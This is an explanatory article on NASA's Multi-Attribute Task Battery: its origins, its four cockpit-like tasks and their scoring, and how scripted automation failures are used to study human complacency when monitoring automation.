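# The Multi-Attribute Task Battery as a testbed for research on monitoring automation

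## What the battery is and why it was built

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) is a computer program that gives one person four tasks at the same time, each loosely based on something a pilot does in a cockpit. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992), published through NASA's Langley Research Center, presented it as a tool for laboratory studies of performance and workload. Researchers have since used it to study how well people monitor software that does part of their work.

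In a typical experiment of that kind, the participant, often a student, sits at a desktop computer with a joystick. The upper left of the screen shows two lights and four vertical gauges, whose pointers jitter around the middle of their scales. Beside them, a small circle keeps drifting off centre, and the participant steers it back with the joystick. Lower down is a diagram of fuel tanks and pumps. Two of the tanks drain steadily, and the participant switches pumps on and off to hold both at a target level. In the fourth task, a voice in the headphones reads out radio call signs, and the participant retunes a channel on the screen after hearing the right one. Experiments on automation sometimes leave out the radio task.

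The experimenter tells the participant beforehand that software will handle the gauges. When a pointer goes out of range, the software normally corrects it within a few seconds, so the participant can concentrate on steering and pumping. Occasionally there is an automation failure, a scripted event in which the software leaves the pointer out of range. If the participant doesn't notice and press the key for that gauge in time, the fault clears itself and counts as a miss. The session is divided into blocks, often of ten minutes, and for each block the experimenter calculates the detection rate, the percentage of failures that the participant noticed and corrected in time.

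The gauge window's name makes it easy to confuse the system monitoring task with automation monitoring. In the system monitoring task, a participant watches the lights and gauges for abnormal readings. Automation monitoring means watching software perform any task in order to catch the software's failures. In the session above, the participant has handed the system monitoring task over to software and is now monitoring automation, though still by watching the same gauges.

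The layout has lasted, and Vogl (2024) describes a US Army version with the same four simultaneous subtasks and a measure of workload.

### Operators who become monitors

Supervisory control is work in which a person oversees automated processes and steps in when needed, as a pilot does with the autopilot engaged or an operator does in a power station control room. Arnegard (1991), in *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload*, pointed out that a device that takes over a pilot's manual work also creates a new duty, because the pilot still has to operate the device and so has to monitor it.

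Arnegard, then a graduate student at Old Dominion University in Virginia, thought that automation reduced pilots' work overall, sometimes so much that they grew bored. Automation does some of the work during take-off and landing, when crews are busiest, but for the rest of the flight it more or less flies the aircraft while the crew watches. She cited earlier research in which operators often rated boredom as more stressful than overload, and argued that a bored person is much more likely to err when something unexpected happens.

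In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992) drew on earlier work to link errors in highly automated aircraft to the pilot's awareness of the system, the load of monitoring it, and the ability to return to manual control. They also repeated a common explanation, that engineers had automated whatever technical progress allowed without enough thought for what pilots could and could not do with the result.

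In this field, complacency means monitoring automation less closely than it warrants and so missing its failures. The word has not always had this meaning. Arnegard used "automatic complacency", a phrase from 1978, for the state of mind of an operator with too little to do. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues instead connected complacency with over-reliance on the automated system. Parasuraman and Riley later called such over-reliance "misuse", which can lead to failures of monitoring. They listed workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor.

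Having too little to do and relying too much on a machine don't always occur together. A bored pilot may watch the instruments closely because there is nothing else to do, while a busy pilot may ignore them because the autopilot has never failed. The monitoring experiments on the battery mostly concern people like the busy pilot.

"Busy" can refer to task load or workload. Task load is the demand the experimenter sets through the number of tasks, the frequency of events and the difficulty of holding the drifting circle. Workload is the mental burden that demand places on the person, which researchers can only infer from ratings, performance or physiological measurements. Arnegard took her definition of workload from Sandra Hart of NASA, who counted the pilot's skill, choice of strategy, effort and emotional response among its sources, as well as the mission and the equipment. Two people under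 the same task load may therefore have quite different workloads, and adding a task does not by itself show that anyone found the session harder.

Before her main experiment, Arnegard tested whether different combinations of tasks produced different levels of workload. Sixteen graduate students worked through four combinations, from the gauges and fuel alone up to all four jobs together, and rated their workload every few minutes. She reported that the ratings confirmed four distinct levels. The instructions that Comstock and Arnegard suggested for participants use little jargon at first, and begin by saying that the research concerns performance at varying levels of "busyness".

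### What NASA wanted from it

Arnegard originally wanted to study how people reorganise their work when the load changes, rather than how they miss automation failures. She wanted to know which task they put first, how they divide their attention, and what they hand over to another person or to a machine. She called this strategic behaviour, and complained that researchers had hardly studied it in flight except in fragments, such as a single landing. She needed a program that allowed for this behaviour in a laboratory, and Comstock, a Langley researcher who had given her an internship, wrote one.

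Two earlier programs from NASA's Ames Research Center came close to what the battery was built to do. Window/PANES gave participants a tracking task in heading, altitude and speed, a map, up to four gauges and a window for written messages. SCORE, short for Strategic Control of Response Efficiency, combined tracking, monitoring and scheduling. It had a planning window that showed the upcoming workload, and participants could temporarily automate parts of the work.

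Both programs allowed the load to vary during a session, which was one of Arnegard's requirements. Neither readily supplied spoken messages, though a pilot has to listen as well as look. Their problem-solving tasks also had only right or wrong answers, so there were not several different ways to do them well.

Comstock and Arnegard named the radio and fuel tasks among the features "not found in existing computer-based tasks". The radio task simulates calls from air traffic control. In the fuel task, which they called resource management, participants can reach the same target in many ways. They can feed the two main tanks through different pumps, and they can build up a reserve early or wait until the level drops.

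They also claimed as new a scheduling window, which shows when the tracking and radio tasks will need attention over the next eight minutes, and the option of switching tasks between manual and automatic control. This claim is weaker because, by Arnegard's own description, SCORE, from another NASA centre, already had a planning window and a way to automate parts of the work. Putting all four features into one program was still a real step.

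At first, software could take over only the tracking task. Automatic fuel management was added in September 1991, according to Comstock's notes in the program. NASA's list of script commands had no command for automating the gauge task, although later monitoring experiments relied on that automation.

Comstock and Arnegard offered the battery as a benchmark, a common set of tasks for a wide range of laboratory studies. They wanted tasks analogous to what crew members do in flight, a high degree of experimenter control, performance data on every subtask, and the freedom to use participants who are not pilots. The experimenter controls events through a script, a text file in which each line gives a time and an event, such as a pointer moving off centre at 22 minutes and 19 seconds. All participants given the same script face the same events at the same times. The program writes a separate data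 file for each task, so a researcher can see, for example, that someone held the fuel steady while neglecting the lights. The suggested instructions for participants assume little prior knowledge and include an explanation of how to use a mouse.

In her main experiment, Arnegard had twenty-four students work the battery for four 64-minute sessions over two days, at four levels of load. They improved with practice and did worse as the load rose. They also developed a strategy for the fuel task that helped them when the load was high, and Arnegard reported that this strategy was associated with "errors of complacency". This is only an early hint, because the automation in NASA's version had no setting that made it fail, so the students never had the chance to miss an automation failure.

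### Why an automation laboratory adopted it

Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America in Washington used the battery for a different purpose. In work for the Naval Air Warfare Center, they were studying adaptive automation, in which the division of tasks between pilot and machine changes during the flight as the demands on the pilot change. Its advocates expected it to keep pilots aware of the system, even out their workload and preserve their manual skills. The group surveyed the literature and found few studies of how adaptive automation affected performance. Most earlier experiments on automation had fixed at the outset which tasks were manual and which were automatic. According to the group, none had switched the same operator back and forth between the two modes, which is necessary for testing an adaptive system.

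The group needed a set of tasks for its simulations, and listed six criteria for choosing them:

1. The tasks should be analogous to some of the things crew members do in flight.
2. They should also relate directly to tasks that psychologists had already studied in research on cognition and human performance, or have counterparts there.
3. There should be a balance between fidelity to real aircraft operations and experimental control, "with a bias towards experimental control", at least early in the research.
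4. The hardware and software should be modest: a cheap personal computer, not a graphics workstation or a minicomputer.
5. Performance data should be available continuously for each task, at sampling rates that the experimenter chooses.
6. Pilots and non-pilots alike should be able to do the tasks.

The group judged that the NASA program met these criteria to varying degrees. Tracking and gauge monitoring have a long history in both cockpits and psychology laboratories. Every pilot manages fuel and answers the radio, but experimental psychologists had not studied these tasks systematically, so there was little data or theory to compare new results with. Parasuraman and colleagues did not consider this a major drawback, because the two tasks still allowed good control and continuous measurement, non-pilots could do them, and they made the battery more realistic.

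The third criterion conflicts with the first, and the group was open about which it favored. Control makes a result easier to explain. Suppose two groups of participants see the same pointer go out of range at the same minute and differ only in how reliable the software has been so far. If one group catches fewer failures, there are few possible explanations other than the difference in reliability.

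The drawback is that the engine-temperature gauge isn't connected to an engine, and a student who overlooks a fault puts no passengers at risk. Parasuraman and colleagues conceded that the graphics did not exactly replicate any real system, but they thought the constantly moving displays had very much the "feel" of a cockpit or a power plant control room. Before using the program, they revised it extensively, partly so that a script could automate the gauges and make that automation fail.

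For research on monitoring, the tasks also have to compete for the participant's attention. In an early experiment with eight participants, scores on tracking, gauges and fuel all fell when people went from one task to two, and fell further when they had more. The fuel scores were the least sensitive to the added tasks, probably because participants differed so much. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the losses mainly to a shortage of mental resources, and less to people's eyes and hands being in only one place at a time. Eight people are too few to settle the cause, but the decline was systematic.

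A single vigilance task lacks this competition. In the usual laboratory study of vigilance, a person watches one display for a long time and reports a rare signal. The researcher learns how well detection holds up over the watch, but not how it changes when the person has something more pressing to do. With the battery, an experimenter can keep the gauges, the failures and their timing the same and change only the conditions around them, by adding the steering and fuel tasks or by making the software more reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) did this and found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whereas people who also had other tasks missed many. Because the program scores the other tasks as well, a researcher can also check whether the people who neglected the gauges steered any better as a result.

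## The four tasks and how they are scored

Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America published the rules and settings of its revised version in 1992. Most come from NASA's program, but a few differ in ways that affect the scores. Experimenters can also change many of the settings. NASA's later version, MATB-II (documented by Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011), stores the timeouts, pump rates and tank levels in a configuration file. The rules are simplest in manual mode, where the participant does everything by hand.

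### Tracking

The green circle in the tracking window represents the aircraft's deviation from its course. The participant has to keep the circle inside a small dashed rectangle at the centre of the window, where the dashed axes cross. If the participant does nothing, the circle drifts towards the edge of the window.

Psychologists call this compensatory tracking. The screen shows only the remaining error, so participants can't see separately how far the program has pushed the circle and how far their own steering has moved it. The task is two-dimensional because the circle drifts both sideways and up and down. The joystick uses first-order control, also called velocity control, so the stick's position sets the circle's speed, not its location. If the participant holds the stick slightly to the left, the circle keeps moving slowly left. To bring the circle back from the right, the participant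 pushes left, then eases off as it nears the centre to avoid overshooting.

The drift is produced by a forcing function, a sum of sine waves whose frequencies are not whole multiples of one another, so the path takes a long time to repeat and is hard to learn. The frequency of the fastest wave sets the difficulty. Parasuraman and colleagues tried 0.016, 0.064 and 0.112 hertz on twelve volunteers from their own laboratory and department. Errors grew with the frequency, and the group adopted the middle value as its standard because it left room for both easier and harder conditions. At 0.064 hertz the fastest wave takes nearly 16 seconds per cycle, so the task requires steady attention more than quick reflexes. The volunteers did equally well with a mouse, but they found the joystick easier to use, and it is closer to what a pilot holds.

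Ten times a second, the program samples the control inputs and derives the circle's distance from the centre, horizontally (x) and vertically (y). From these samples it calculates the root mean square (RMS) error, the typical size of the deviation:

RMS error = √( Σ [xᵢ² + (K · yᵢ)²] / N )

N is the number of samples, which is ten for each one-second period. K is the monitor's horizontal resolution divided by its vertical resolution. It converts vertical pixels into horizontal ones, which is necessary because the pixels on these monitors were taller than they were wide. NASA's program ran at 640 by 350 pixels, so K is about 1.83.

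Suppose the circle sits 30 pixels to the right of the centre and 20 pixels above it for the first half-second, then 10 pixels to the right and level with the centre for the next half-second. The 20 vertical pixels convert to 36.6 horizontal ones. Each of the first five samples then contributes 30² + 36.6², or about 2,237, and each of the last five contributes 10², or 100. The mean is about 1,169, and its square root is 34.2. The plain average of the circle's distance from the centre would be 28.7. Squaring gives extra weight to large deviations, so one large deviation raises the score more than several small ones.

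Taken literally, K overcorrects for the shape of the pixels. On the usual 4:3 monitor, a pixel at this resolution was about 1.37 times as tall as it was wide, so a factor of 1.83 gives a vertical error more weight than a horizontal error of the same length on the screen.

Parasuraman and colleagues averaged the one-second scores over a block of five or ten minutes. NASA's program lets the experimenter choose a scoring interval from 1 to 15 seconds, and the choice slightly changes the result. In a sample data file that Comstock and Arnegard printed, two successive 15-second intervals have RMS errors of 18.5 and 39.6, which average 29.0. Pooling the same samples into a single 30-second interval gives an RMS error of 30.9.

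Comparing tracking scores between laboratories is more difficult. The errors in NASA's sample file range from about 12 to 54 pixels, but the averages that Parasuraman and colleagues plotted for their volunteers lie between 200 and 600. The tracking window in NASA's program is only about 320 pixels wide, so the circle cannot move much more than 160 pixels horizontally from the centre. Either the unit or the window must have changed in the revision. NASA's setup program also lets the experimenter adjust the control's sensitivity on a scale from 1 to 48. A tracking score is therefore useful mainly for comparison with others from the same experiment.

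The score also does not quite match the participants' instructions. They are told to keep the circle inside the rectangle, but the formula measures the circle's distance in pixels from the exact centre. Someone who lets the circle drift within the rectangle follows the instructions but gets a worse score than someone who keeps it at the centre.

### System monitoring

The system monitoring task has two parts, lights and gauges. The green light on the left is normally on, and the participant presses a key when it goes out. The red light on the right is normally off, and the participant presses another key when it comes on. If the participant doesn't respond, the light returns to normal after a set time, typically 15 seconds, which is NASA's default.

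Four vertical gauges sit below the lights. In the Catholic University version, they show the temperature and pressure of two engines. Normally, each pointer moves up and down within one marked unit of the middle of its scale. A fault shifts the centre of this movement up or down. The participant responds by pressing that gauge's key, which is the same for both directions.

A fault in a gauge is harder to see than one in a light. In NASA's program listing, a normal pointer swings about eight pixels above and below the middle of the scale, and a fault moves the centre of the swing by eleven pixels. After an upward fault, the pointer swings between 3 and 19 pixels above the middle and is still within the normal range more than a third of the time. A participant who glances at the gauge then will see nothing wrong. The four pointers also move at different speeds, taking between about 3.5 and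 8 seconds for a full swing, so the participant may have to look twice or keep looking for a second or two. This is presumably why Parasuraman and colleagues called the gauge part "probability monitoring".

After a correct response, the pointer jumps back to the middle and stays still for 1.5 seconds, and in NASA's version a yellow bar lights up under the gauge. After a miss, the pointer goes back to its normal movement. In the Catholic University version, this happens 10 seconds after the fault began, compared with NASA's default of 20 seconds.

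The program records every key press and times the correct ones to a tenth of a second. Parasuraman and colleagues used this record to calculate three scores for each five- or ten-minute period. The hit rate is the percentage of faults that the participant responded to correctly in time. The false alarm rate measures responses made when nothing was wrong, and the mean reaction time covers correct responses only. The researchers also recorded the rare cases in which a participant noticed a fault but pressed the key for the wrong gauge.

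The timeout affects both the hit rate and the reaction time. Suppose a participant would respond to three gauge faults after 3, 5 and 12 seconds. With NASA's 20-second limit, all three are hits and the mean reaction time is 6.7 seconds. With the 10-second limit, the third fault clears before the participant responds. The hit rate drops to 67 percent, but the mean reaction time falls to 4 seconds because it covers only the two quicker responses. Anyone comparing gauge scores from two experiments has to check the timeouts first, and has to read the hit rate and the reaction time together.

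False alarms are hard to express as a percentage because several minutes of normal gauge readings don't contain a countable number of chances to press the key by mistake. A count of false alarms per block is easier to interpret.

NASA's data file records hits, misses and false alarms in one column. A hit appears as a positive reaction time, such as 3.68 seconds; a miss as a negative number, such as −20.10; and a false alarm as zero. Averaging the column without first separating these outcomes gives a meaningless result.

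In the group's experiment with eight participants, accuracy was above 93 percent whenever people had only one or two tasks to do. With so few misses, the hit rate hardly distinguishes one person from another, and most of the information about how people differ comes from their reaction times.

### Communications

In the communications task, participants hear messages through headphones. Each message begins with a call sign of three letters and three digits, which the voice repeats once, and then gives an instruction to change the frequency of one of four radios, two for navigation and two for communication. Participants should respond only to messages for their own call sign, NGT504, which stays on the screen throughout.

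When the message is for NGT504, the participant selects the correct radio with the up and down arrow keys and changes its frequency with the left and right arrow keys, in steps of 0.2 megahertz. In NASA's version the participant then presses Enter to confirm the change, a step that Parasuraman and colleagues do not list.

The communications window shows the call sign, the radios and their current frequencies, but not the spoken instruction. Participants can look at a gauge again to check for a fault, but if they were concentrating on the fuel when a message played, they have to rely on memory.

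Parasuraman and colleagues scored how often participants responded to their own call sign and to other call signs, and how quickly they reacted. Researchers can also score how long participants take to begin changing the frequency and whether they choose the correct radio and frequency. False alarms are easier to score here than on the gauges, because each message for another aircraft is one clear opportunity for a false alarm. A response can also be partly right, as when someone recognises the call sign but tunes the wrong radio. A single percentage of correct responses would not distinguish mishearing the call sign from forgetting the frequency.

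Reaction times on this task can't be compared with those on the gauges, because NASA's program logs the time when a message begins and the participant can do little until the voice has finished. In the sample file, the first key press came 8.7, 8.6 and 10.2 seconds after the start of three messages, while several responses on the gauges in the same session took between 3 and 6 seconds. The longer times on the radio don't show that the participant was slower to notice the call sign, since the message itself must account for part of the delay.

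The scorer also has to decide what counts as the right frequency. In one practice example from NASA's instructions, the participant has to set the second navigation radio to 111.6. In the program, that radio starts at 110.3 and moves in steps of 0.2, so the participant can reach 111.5 or 111.7 but not 111.6.

The task needed a second computer with a voice card. The Catholic University group did not yet have one when it ran its experiment with eight participants, so that experiment used only the other three tasks.

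### Resource management

The resource management task is the only one of the four in which the participant can plan several minutes ahead. The window shows six tanks with pumps between them. Tanks A and B, the main tanks, each hold up to 4,000 gallons and lose 800 gallons a minute. The participant has to keep both at 2,500 gallons. Tanks C and D are reserves that hold up to 2,000 gallons each. The other two are supply tanks that never run out.

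A session starts with about 2,500 gallons in each main tank, about 1,000 in each reserve tank, and all the pumps off. The participant switches a pump on by pressing its number key, and off by pressing the key again. Each pump moves fuel in one direction only:

| Pump | From | To | Gallons per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tank C | Tank A | 800 |
| 2 | First supply tank | Tank A | 600 |
| 3 | Tank D | Tank B | 800 |
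| 4 | Second supply tank | Tank B | 600 |
| 5 | First supply tank | Tank C | 600 |
| 6 | Second supply tank | Tank D | 600 |
| 7 | Tank A | Tank B | 400 |
| 8 | Tank B | Tank A | 400 |

NASA's version uses the same numbers but labels them "units" instead of gallons. A shaded bar beside each main tank marks the acceptable range, which NASA's instructions give as 2,000 to 3,000 units. The instructions also tell participants that 2,500 is best and that they may use any strategy they like.

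If the participant leaves all the pumps off, tank A falls to 2,000 gallons in 37.5 seconds and is empty in just over three minutes. Pump 2 can stay on all the time, since its supply never runs out, but it brings in only 600 gallons a minute and the tank loses 800. Pump 1 delivers 800 gallons a minute, so it has to run for an average of 15 seconds a minute to cover the 200-gallon shortfall.

However, pump 1 draws on tank C, whose 1,000 gallons would last five minutes at an average of 200 gallons a minute. To keep the level in tank C steady, the participant has to run pump 5 for a third of the time. The same calculation applies to tank B, with pumps 4, 3 and 6. Pumps 7 and 8 only move fuel between the two main tanks, so they are useful only when one has too much and the other too little.

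NASA's sample log agrees almost exactly with these figures. With only pump 2 feeding it, tank A lost 105 units in 30 seconds, compared with the 100 expected at a loss of 200 a minute. The numbers differ because the program updates the levels every two seconds in whole units, rounding a loss of 6.67 up to 7.

The log also includes a case in which nobody refilled the reserve, tank C. The participant started pump 1 at 24.6 seconds, when tank C held 1,005 units. At 100 seconds tank C ran dry and the program shut pump 1 off. By then tank A had risen to 2,738 units, which seemed high enough. Over the next four minutes or so its level fell, apart from a brief top-up from tank B, and six minutes into the session it was just below 2,000. For two of those minutes pump 5, the only pump that can refill tank C, was out of order.

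The experimenter's script sets the time and length of such pump faults. During a fault, the pump shows a red light and no fuel can pass through it. The participant can't repair the pump and can only work around it. When the fault ends, the pump is off, even if it was on before. The program also switches off all pumps leading into a full tank or out of an empty one, and the participant has to switch them back on.

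Suppose pump 2 fails for 60 seconds, and the participant doesn't notice and keeps running pump 1 for a quarter of the time. Tank A misses the 600 gallons that pump 2 would have delivered and falls from 2,500 to 1,900, below the acceptable range. A participant who sees the red light at once can leave pump 1 on for the whole minute, which replaces the 800 gallons the tank loses and keeps its level steady. The reserve then falls from 1,000 gallons to 200, or to 800 if pump 5 is running. The participant still has to remember to switch pump 2 back on, because it would deliver another 600 gallons in every further minute.

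The main score, as with tracking, is an RMS error, here the deviation of the fuel levels in tanks A and B from 2,500 gallons. Parasuraman and colleagues calculated it over 30-second periods and averaged the results over each block. They also suggested counting how often the participant switches on a pump, but noted that the count can be interpreted only by comparing it with the best possible strategy.

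The RMS error has a similar weakness. Two participants may both keep tank A within the acceptable range and get very different scores. Suppose the first runs pump 1 for 15 seconds in every minute. The level then varies by only 150 gallons, and if it stays centred on 2,500, the RMS error is about 43. The second runs pump 1 for 100 seconds, which raises the level from 2,000 gallons to 3,000, then turns it off and ignores the tank for the five minutes that the level takes to fall back to 2,000. Over the whole cycle, the RMS error is about 289. Yet the second participant may well be handling the four tasks better, because those five minutes are free for watching the gauges and steering, provided that no pump fails and tank C has enough fuel.

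The scale is also uneven, because a full tank is 1,500 gallons from the target and an empty one is 2,500 gallons away. A participant who errs toward too much fuel therefore risks a smaller deviation.

In Parasuraman and colleagues' eight-person experiment, the average fuel error was between 700 and 1,200 gallons, well outside NASA's acceptable range. They offered three possible reasons why the fuel scores changed so little when tasks were added. RMS error may have been the wrong measure. People may have needed more practice, since those who did the single tasks before the combinations had extremely high errors on the fuel task alone. And participants probably used different strategies, because this task allows more freedom than the others. The researchers informally asked participants about their strategies but learned nothing reliable. More than one of these reasons could be true, and there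 is no way to separate them with eight participants. The arithmetic above shows that strategy alone can produce large differences in scores, even among people who make no mistakes.

### What the tasks draw on, and the trouble with a total

Parasuraman and colleagues classed tracking as perceptual-motor, system monitoring as perceptual-cognitive, and fuel management as cognitive-strategic. Tracking requires visual attention and steady manual control, while system monitoring mostly requires the patience to keep checking the gauges. Fuel management requires planning and remembering which pumps are on. The communications task, which they did not include in this classification, requires listening and briefly remembering a radio and a frequency.

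The tasks also differ in how soon they need a response. The circle needs correcting almost all the time. In the Catholic University version, participants have 10 seconds to respond to a gauge fault. A radio message plays only once. The fuel can usually be left for half a minute without much harm. In the eight-person experiment, participants steered with the right hand and used the left for both the gauges and the pumps. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that participants rarely needed the left hand for both at once, and that when they did, the pumps could wait until they had dealt with the gauge.

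The sum of the scores is not a meaningful measure of overall performance, because they are in pixels, percentages, seconds and gallons, and higher is better for hit rates but lower is better for the rest. Changing the units can also change which participant ranks higher. Suppose one participant has a tracking error of 30 pixels and a fuel error of 300 gallons, and another has 60 pixels and 260 gallons. The totals are 330 and 320, so the second participant ranks higher. If the fuel error is in thousands of gallons instead, the totals are 30.3 and 60.3, and the first participant ranks higher.

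Researchers can remove the units by expressing each score relative to the group's average and spread, as some composite scores do. They still have to decide how many gallons of fuel error count as much as one missed gauge, and the battery provides no rule for this. Rescaling also treats all four measures as equally informative, but a hit rate on which nearly everyone scores above 93 percent is much less informative than a tracking error that varies widely.

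Participants may also weight the tasks differently from the experimenter. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to give every task equal priority, but when people did all three tasks, their tracking held up better than their reaction times on the gauges. The researchers suspected that participants had protected the tracking because it seemed more important. If the total score weights the tasks equally, a participant who did this could get the same total as one who did moderately well on every task.

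## How a task is automated and made to fail

To study how people monitor automation, software has to take over one of the four tasks and occasionally get it wrong. NASA's program could automate only tracking and resource management, and it could not make the automation fail. In the version that Comstock and Arnegard documented, the fuel window shows the label "AUTO" in automatic mode, and all its numbers disappear. This makes sense if the aim is to relieve the participant of the task, but it doesn't help someone who has to check on the software.

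The Catholic University group started from an earlier version that automated only tracking, and extended automation to every task except communications. The experimenter could switch each of the three tasks between manual and automatic, as NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)* also allows for its component tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues also added settings that make the automation imperfect, which are more important for research on monitoring.

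### Automatic mode

When tracking is automatic, the software disables the joystick and cancels the circle's drift. The circle appears fixed at the centre, apart from a slight jitter that keeps the display from looking static.

In automatic fuel management, the software disables the pump keys and runs the pumps from a script that mimics two experts, members of the laboratory with over 30 hours of practice. The script responds to every change in the fuel levels. Participants sometimes turn on a pump that would have no effect, but the script never does.

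The automatic gauges matter most for the monitoring experiments. In the version that Parasuraman and colleagues used to study automation failures, a green "OK" light above the gauges stays on while everything is normal. At a scripted moment, one pointer's swing shifts away from the middle of its scale. If the software is going to handle the fault, a red warning light comes on and the response keys stop working. The software then corrects the fault in four seconds without any action from the participant.

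In an automation failure, the pointer shifts in the same way, but the green light stays on and the keys work. The participant has the usual 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press its key before the fault clears itself.

The script that moves the pointer can also determine whether a correction follows, so the software does not need to detect anything in either case. The experimenter therefore knows in advance how many failures will occur and when.

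### The cue for a failure

The red light, the most conspicuous event in the window, comes on only when the participant doesn't need to act. When the software misses a fault, the participant gets no alert and has to notice that a pointer is out of range while the red light is off. The lights look just as they do when nothing is wrong, so a participant who watches only the lights will miss every failure.

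In *An Updated Version of the U.S. Air Force Multi-Attribute Task Battery (AF-MATB)*, Miller, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) explain that when the system monitoring task is automated, the two lights no longer need a response and only show the state of the automation. Automating the task therefore also makes it smaller, since the participant has four gauges left to check and no lights to correct.

The red light also saves the participant time. When the Catholic University group first described automatic gauges, it said the four-second delay was meant to let the participant see that the software had found and corrected the fault. With only that delay as a cue, a participant would have to wait more than four seconds before concluding that the software had missed a fault, which leaves less than six seconds to respond. With the light, the participant can respond as soon as the pointer is visibly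 out of range.

Even a failure that lasts 10 seconds is easy to miss for someone with other work to do. If a participant glances at the gauges every 20 seconds and recognises any fault at once, about half of the failures will begin and end between two glances. If the participant glances every 40 seconds, they will catch only about a quarter. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on how often people look, even if they never misread a gauge.

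Versions of the battery differ in how they score unnecessary key presses. In the Catholic University version, participants could ignore the lights and press the key for any pointer that looked wrong. The keys were disabled while the software was handling a fault, so a press then had no effect. In the Air Force version, pressing the key for a gauge that the automation has already dealt with counts as a false alarm. A participant who responds to every pointer that looks wrong could therefore record 14 false alarms in a block in which the software handles 14 faults, with no change in the detection rate.

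### Failures in the other tasks

The Catholic University group could script failures for the gauges and the fuel, but not for tracking. This may be because they defined reliability as the percentage of faults that the software correctly identifies, and tracking has no separate faults to count.

In the fuel task, the automation fails when the software mismanages the tanks. A pump fault alone doesn't count, because the software can work around a broken pump, much as a participant would. Miller and colleagues describe a mode, added to produce automation failures, in which the software normally holds tanks A and B within a range the experimenter chooses. During a failure, one tank drifts past the nearer limit, and the pumps don't behave as they should. For example, a tank may overfill while its pumps appear to be off, or run low while the pumps that should refill it stay off.

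In an example from the manual, tank A holds 2,481 litres when a failure begins. Four seconds later the display shows 2,281 litres, which is below the lower limit of 2,350. The participant then has 10 seconds to press a reset button. A correct press turns the level indicators of both tanks from green to red until the fuel is back in range. The press only records that the participant noticed the failure and does not affect the level in tank A, which follows the same curve either way and is above the limit again after 10 seconds.

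This failure is harder to recognise than one on the gauges. The participant has to know roughly what the pumps should be doing at the current fuel level, whereas on a gauge they only have to see whether the pointer is in range. A low detection rate on the fuel task may therefore reflect a poor understanding of the system as well as infrequent checking.

### Deviations

Failures are one of two kinds of imperfection in the Catholic University version. The other is what the group called a deviation, in which the software does its job correctly but slowly or loosely. All three automated tasks could have deviations:

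| Automated task | Normal performance | Deviation | Share reported by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Circle stays at the centre | Circle drifts to the inner rectangle and back | 50% |
| System monitoring | Correction after 4 seconds | Correction after 10 seconds | 40% |
| Resource management | Pump fault lasts 60 seconds | Pump fault lasts 90 seconds | 25% |

Deviations don't lower the automation's reliability. Software that took 10 seconds to correct every gauge fault would still be 100 percent reliable, because it would miss none. On the gauges, a participant may find it hard to tell a deviation from a missed fault, since the pointer also stays out of range for 10 seconds when both the software and the participant miss a fault. During a deviation, however, the software is already handling the fault and the participant can do nothing about it.

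The group used deviations to estimate roughly how closely people supervise automation that never fails. The figures in the last column come from an experiment with 24 young adults. Software took over tracking for six participants, the gauges for another six and fuel management for six others, in 10-minute blocks that alternated with manual work. The remaining six had no automation. Participants had to note any deviations and report them after the block.

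Such a warning could easily lead participants to treat the probe as a separate task and hunt for deviations. To discourage this, the researchers did not ask about deviations after every block. They also recommended telling participants only that deviations might occur, then leaving them out of some blocks.

Parasuraman and colleagues judged the supervision adequate for tracking and system monitoring but less so for fuel management. That judgment is generous, since participants reported half of the deviations or fewer. The figures are also weak evidence of how closely participants watched. Each comes from only six people, who had to remember what they had seen until the end of the block. The score depended on how many deviations they reported, so a participant who saw one and imagined another could get the same score as one who saw two.

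The ranking of the three tasks is even less certain, because the deviations were not equally easy to see. The circle visibly drifts away from its usual place. In the fuel task, a participant has to notice that a pump's red light has been on for 90 seconds instead of 60, while also steering and checking the gauges. Someone could look at the pumps regularly and still not realise that the fault had lasted too long. The 25 percent may therefore reflect difficulty in judging time more than neglect of the fuel task.

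Using failures avoids most of these problems. The participant has to press a key during the fault, so the score doesn't depend on memory, and the program records which fault each response belonged to.

### Setting the reliability

The experimenter sets the reliability by choosing how many of the scripted faults the software will handle. The group's experiment on failures had 16 gauge faults in each 10-minute block, or one every 37.5 seconds on average. The faults came at unpredictable intervals, four on each gauge, and half were upward shifts and half downward.

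In the high-reliability condition, the software handled 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 percent) and left two for the participant. In the low-reliability condition, it handled nine (56.25 percent) and left seven. The red light came on only for real faults, so all the software's errors were misses, and a green light did not guarantee that there was no fault.

In the constant condition, half of the participants had high reliability in every block and the other half had low reliability. In the variable condition, reliability alternated from block to block, with half of the participants starting high and half starting low. Both conditions therefore averaged 4.5 failures per participant in each block, at a mean reliability of just under 72 percent. Parasuraman and colleagues later centred their 1993 paper on comparing the two conditions, and because of this balance, a difference between them can't come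 from one having more failures.

The script can also turn the automation off entirely. The group did this for the last 20 minutes of the experiment to simulate a catastrophic breakdown, which left participants to handle all 16 faults in each block.

After participants had practised all three tasks by hand, the researchers told them that the gauges would now be automatic and that they should focus on steering and fuel. The researchers also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to respond to anything it missed. Participants who missed failures may still have thought failures were unlikely.

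### How much a detection rate can tell

In a block with two failures, the detection rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A participant with a 70 percent chance of catching any given failure will score 100 percent in about 49 of 100 such blocks, 50 percent in 42 and 0 percent in nine. By chance alone, this participant's score varies with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. With seven failures, the standard deviation is still about 17 points.

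A single block is a poor basis for comparing two participants. If one catches 80 percent of failures in the long run and the other catches 40 percent, the weaker one will catch at least as many as the stronger one in about 35 percent of blocks with two failures.

Researchers can reduce chance error by averaging over several blocks or several people. Ten high-reliability blocks contain 20 failures, which lowers the error for the participant with a 70 percent detection rate to about 10 points. But an average over 100 minutes can't show whether monitoring got worse during that time, which is often what the researcher wants to know. Averaging each block over six equally good participants preserves changes over time, but each average covers only 12 failures and has an error of about 13 points. Differences between real participants add to that error.

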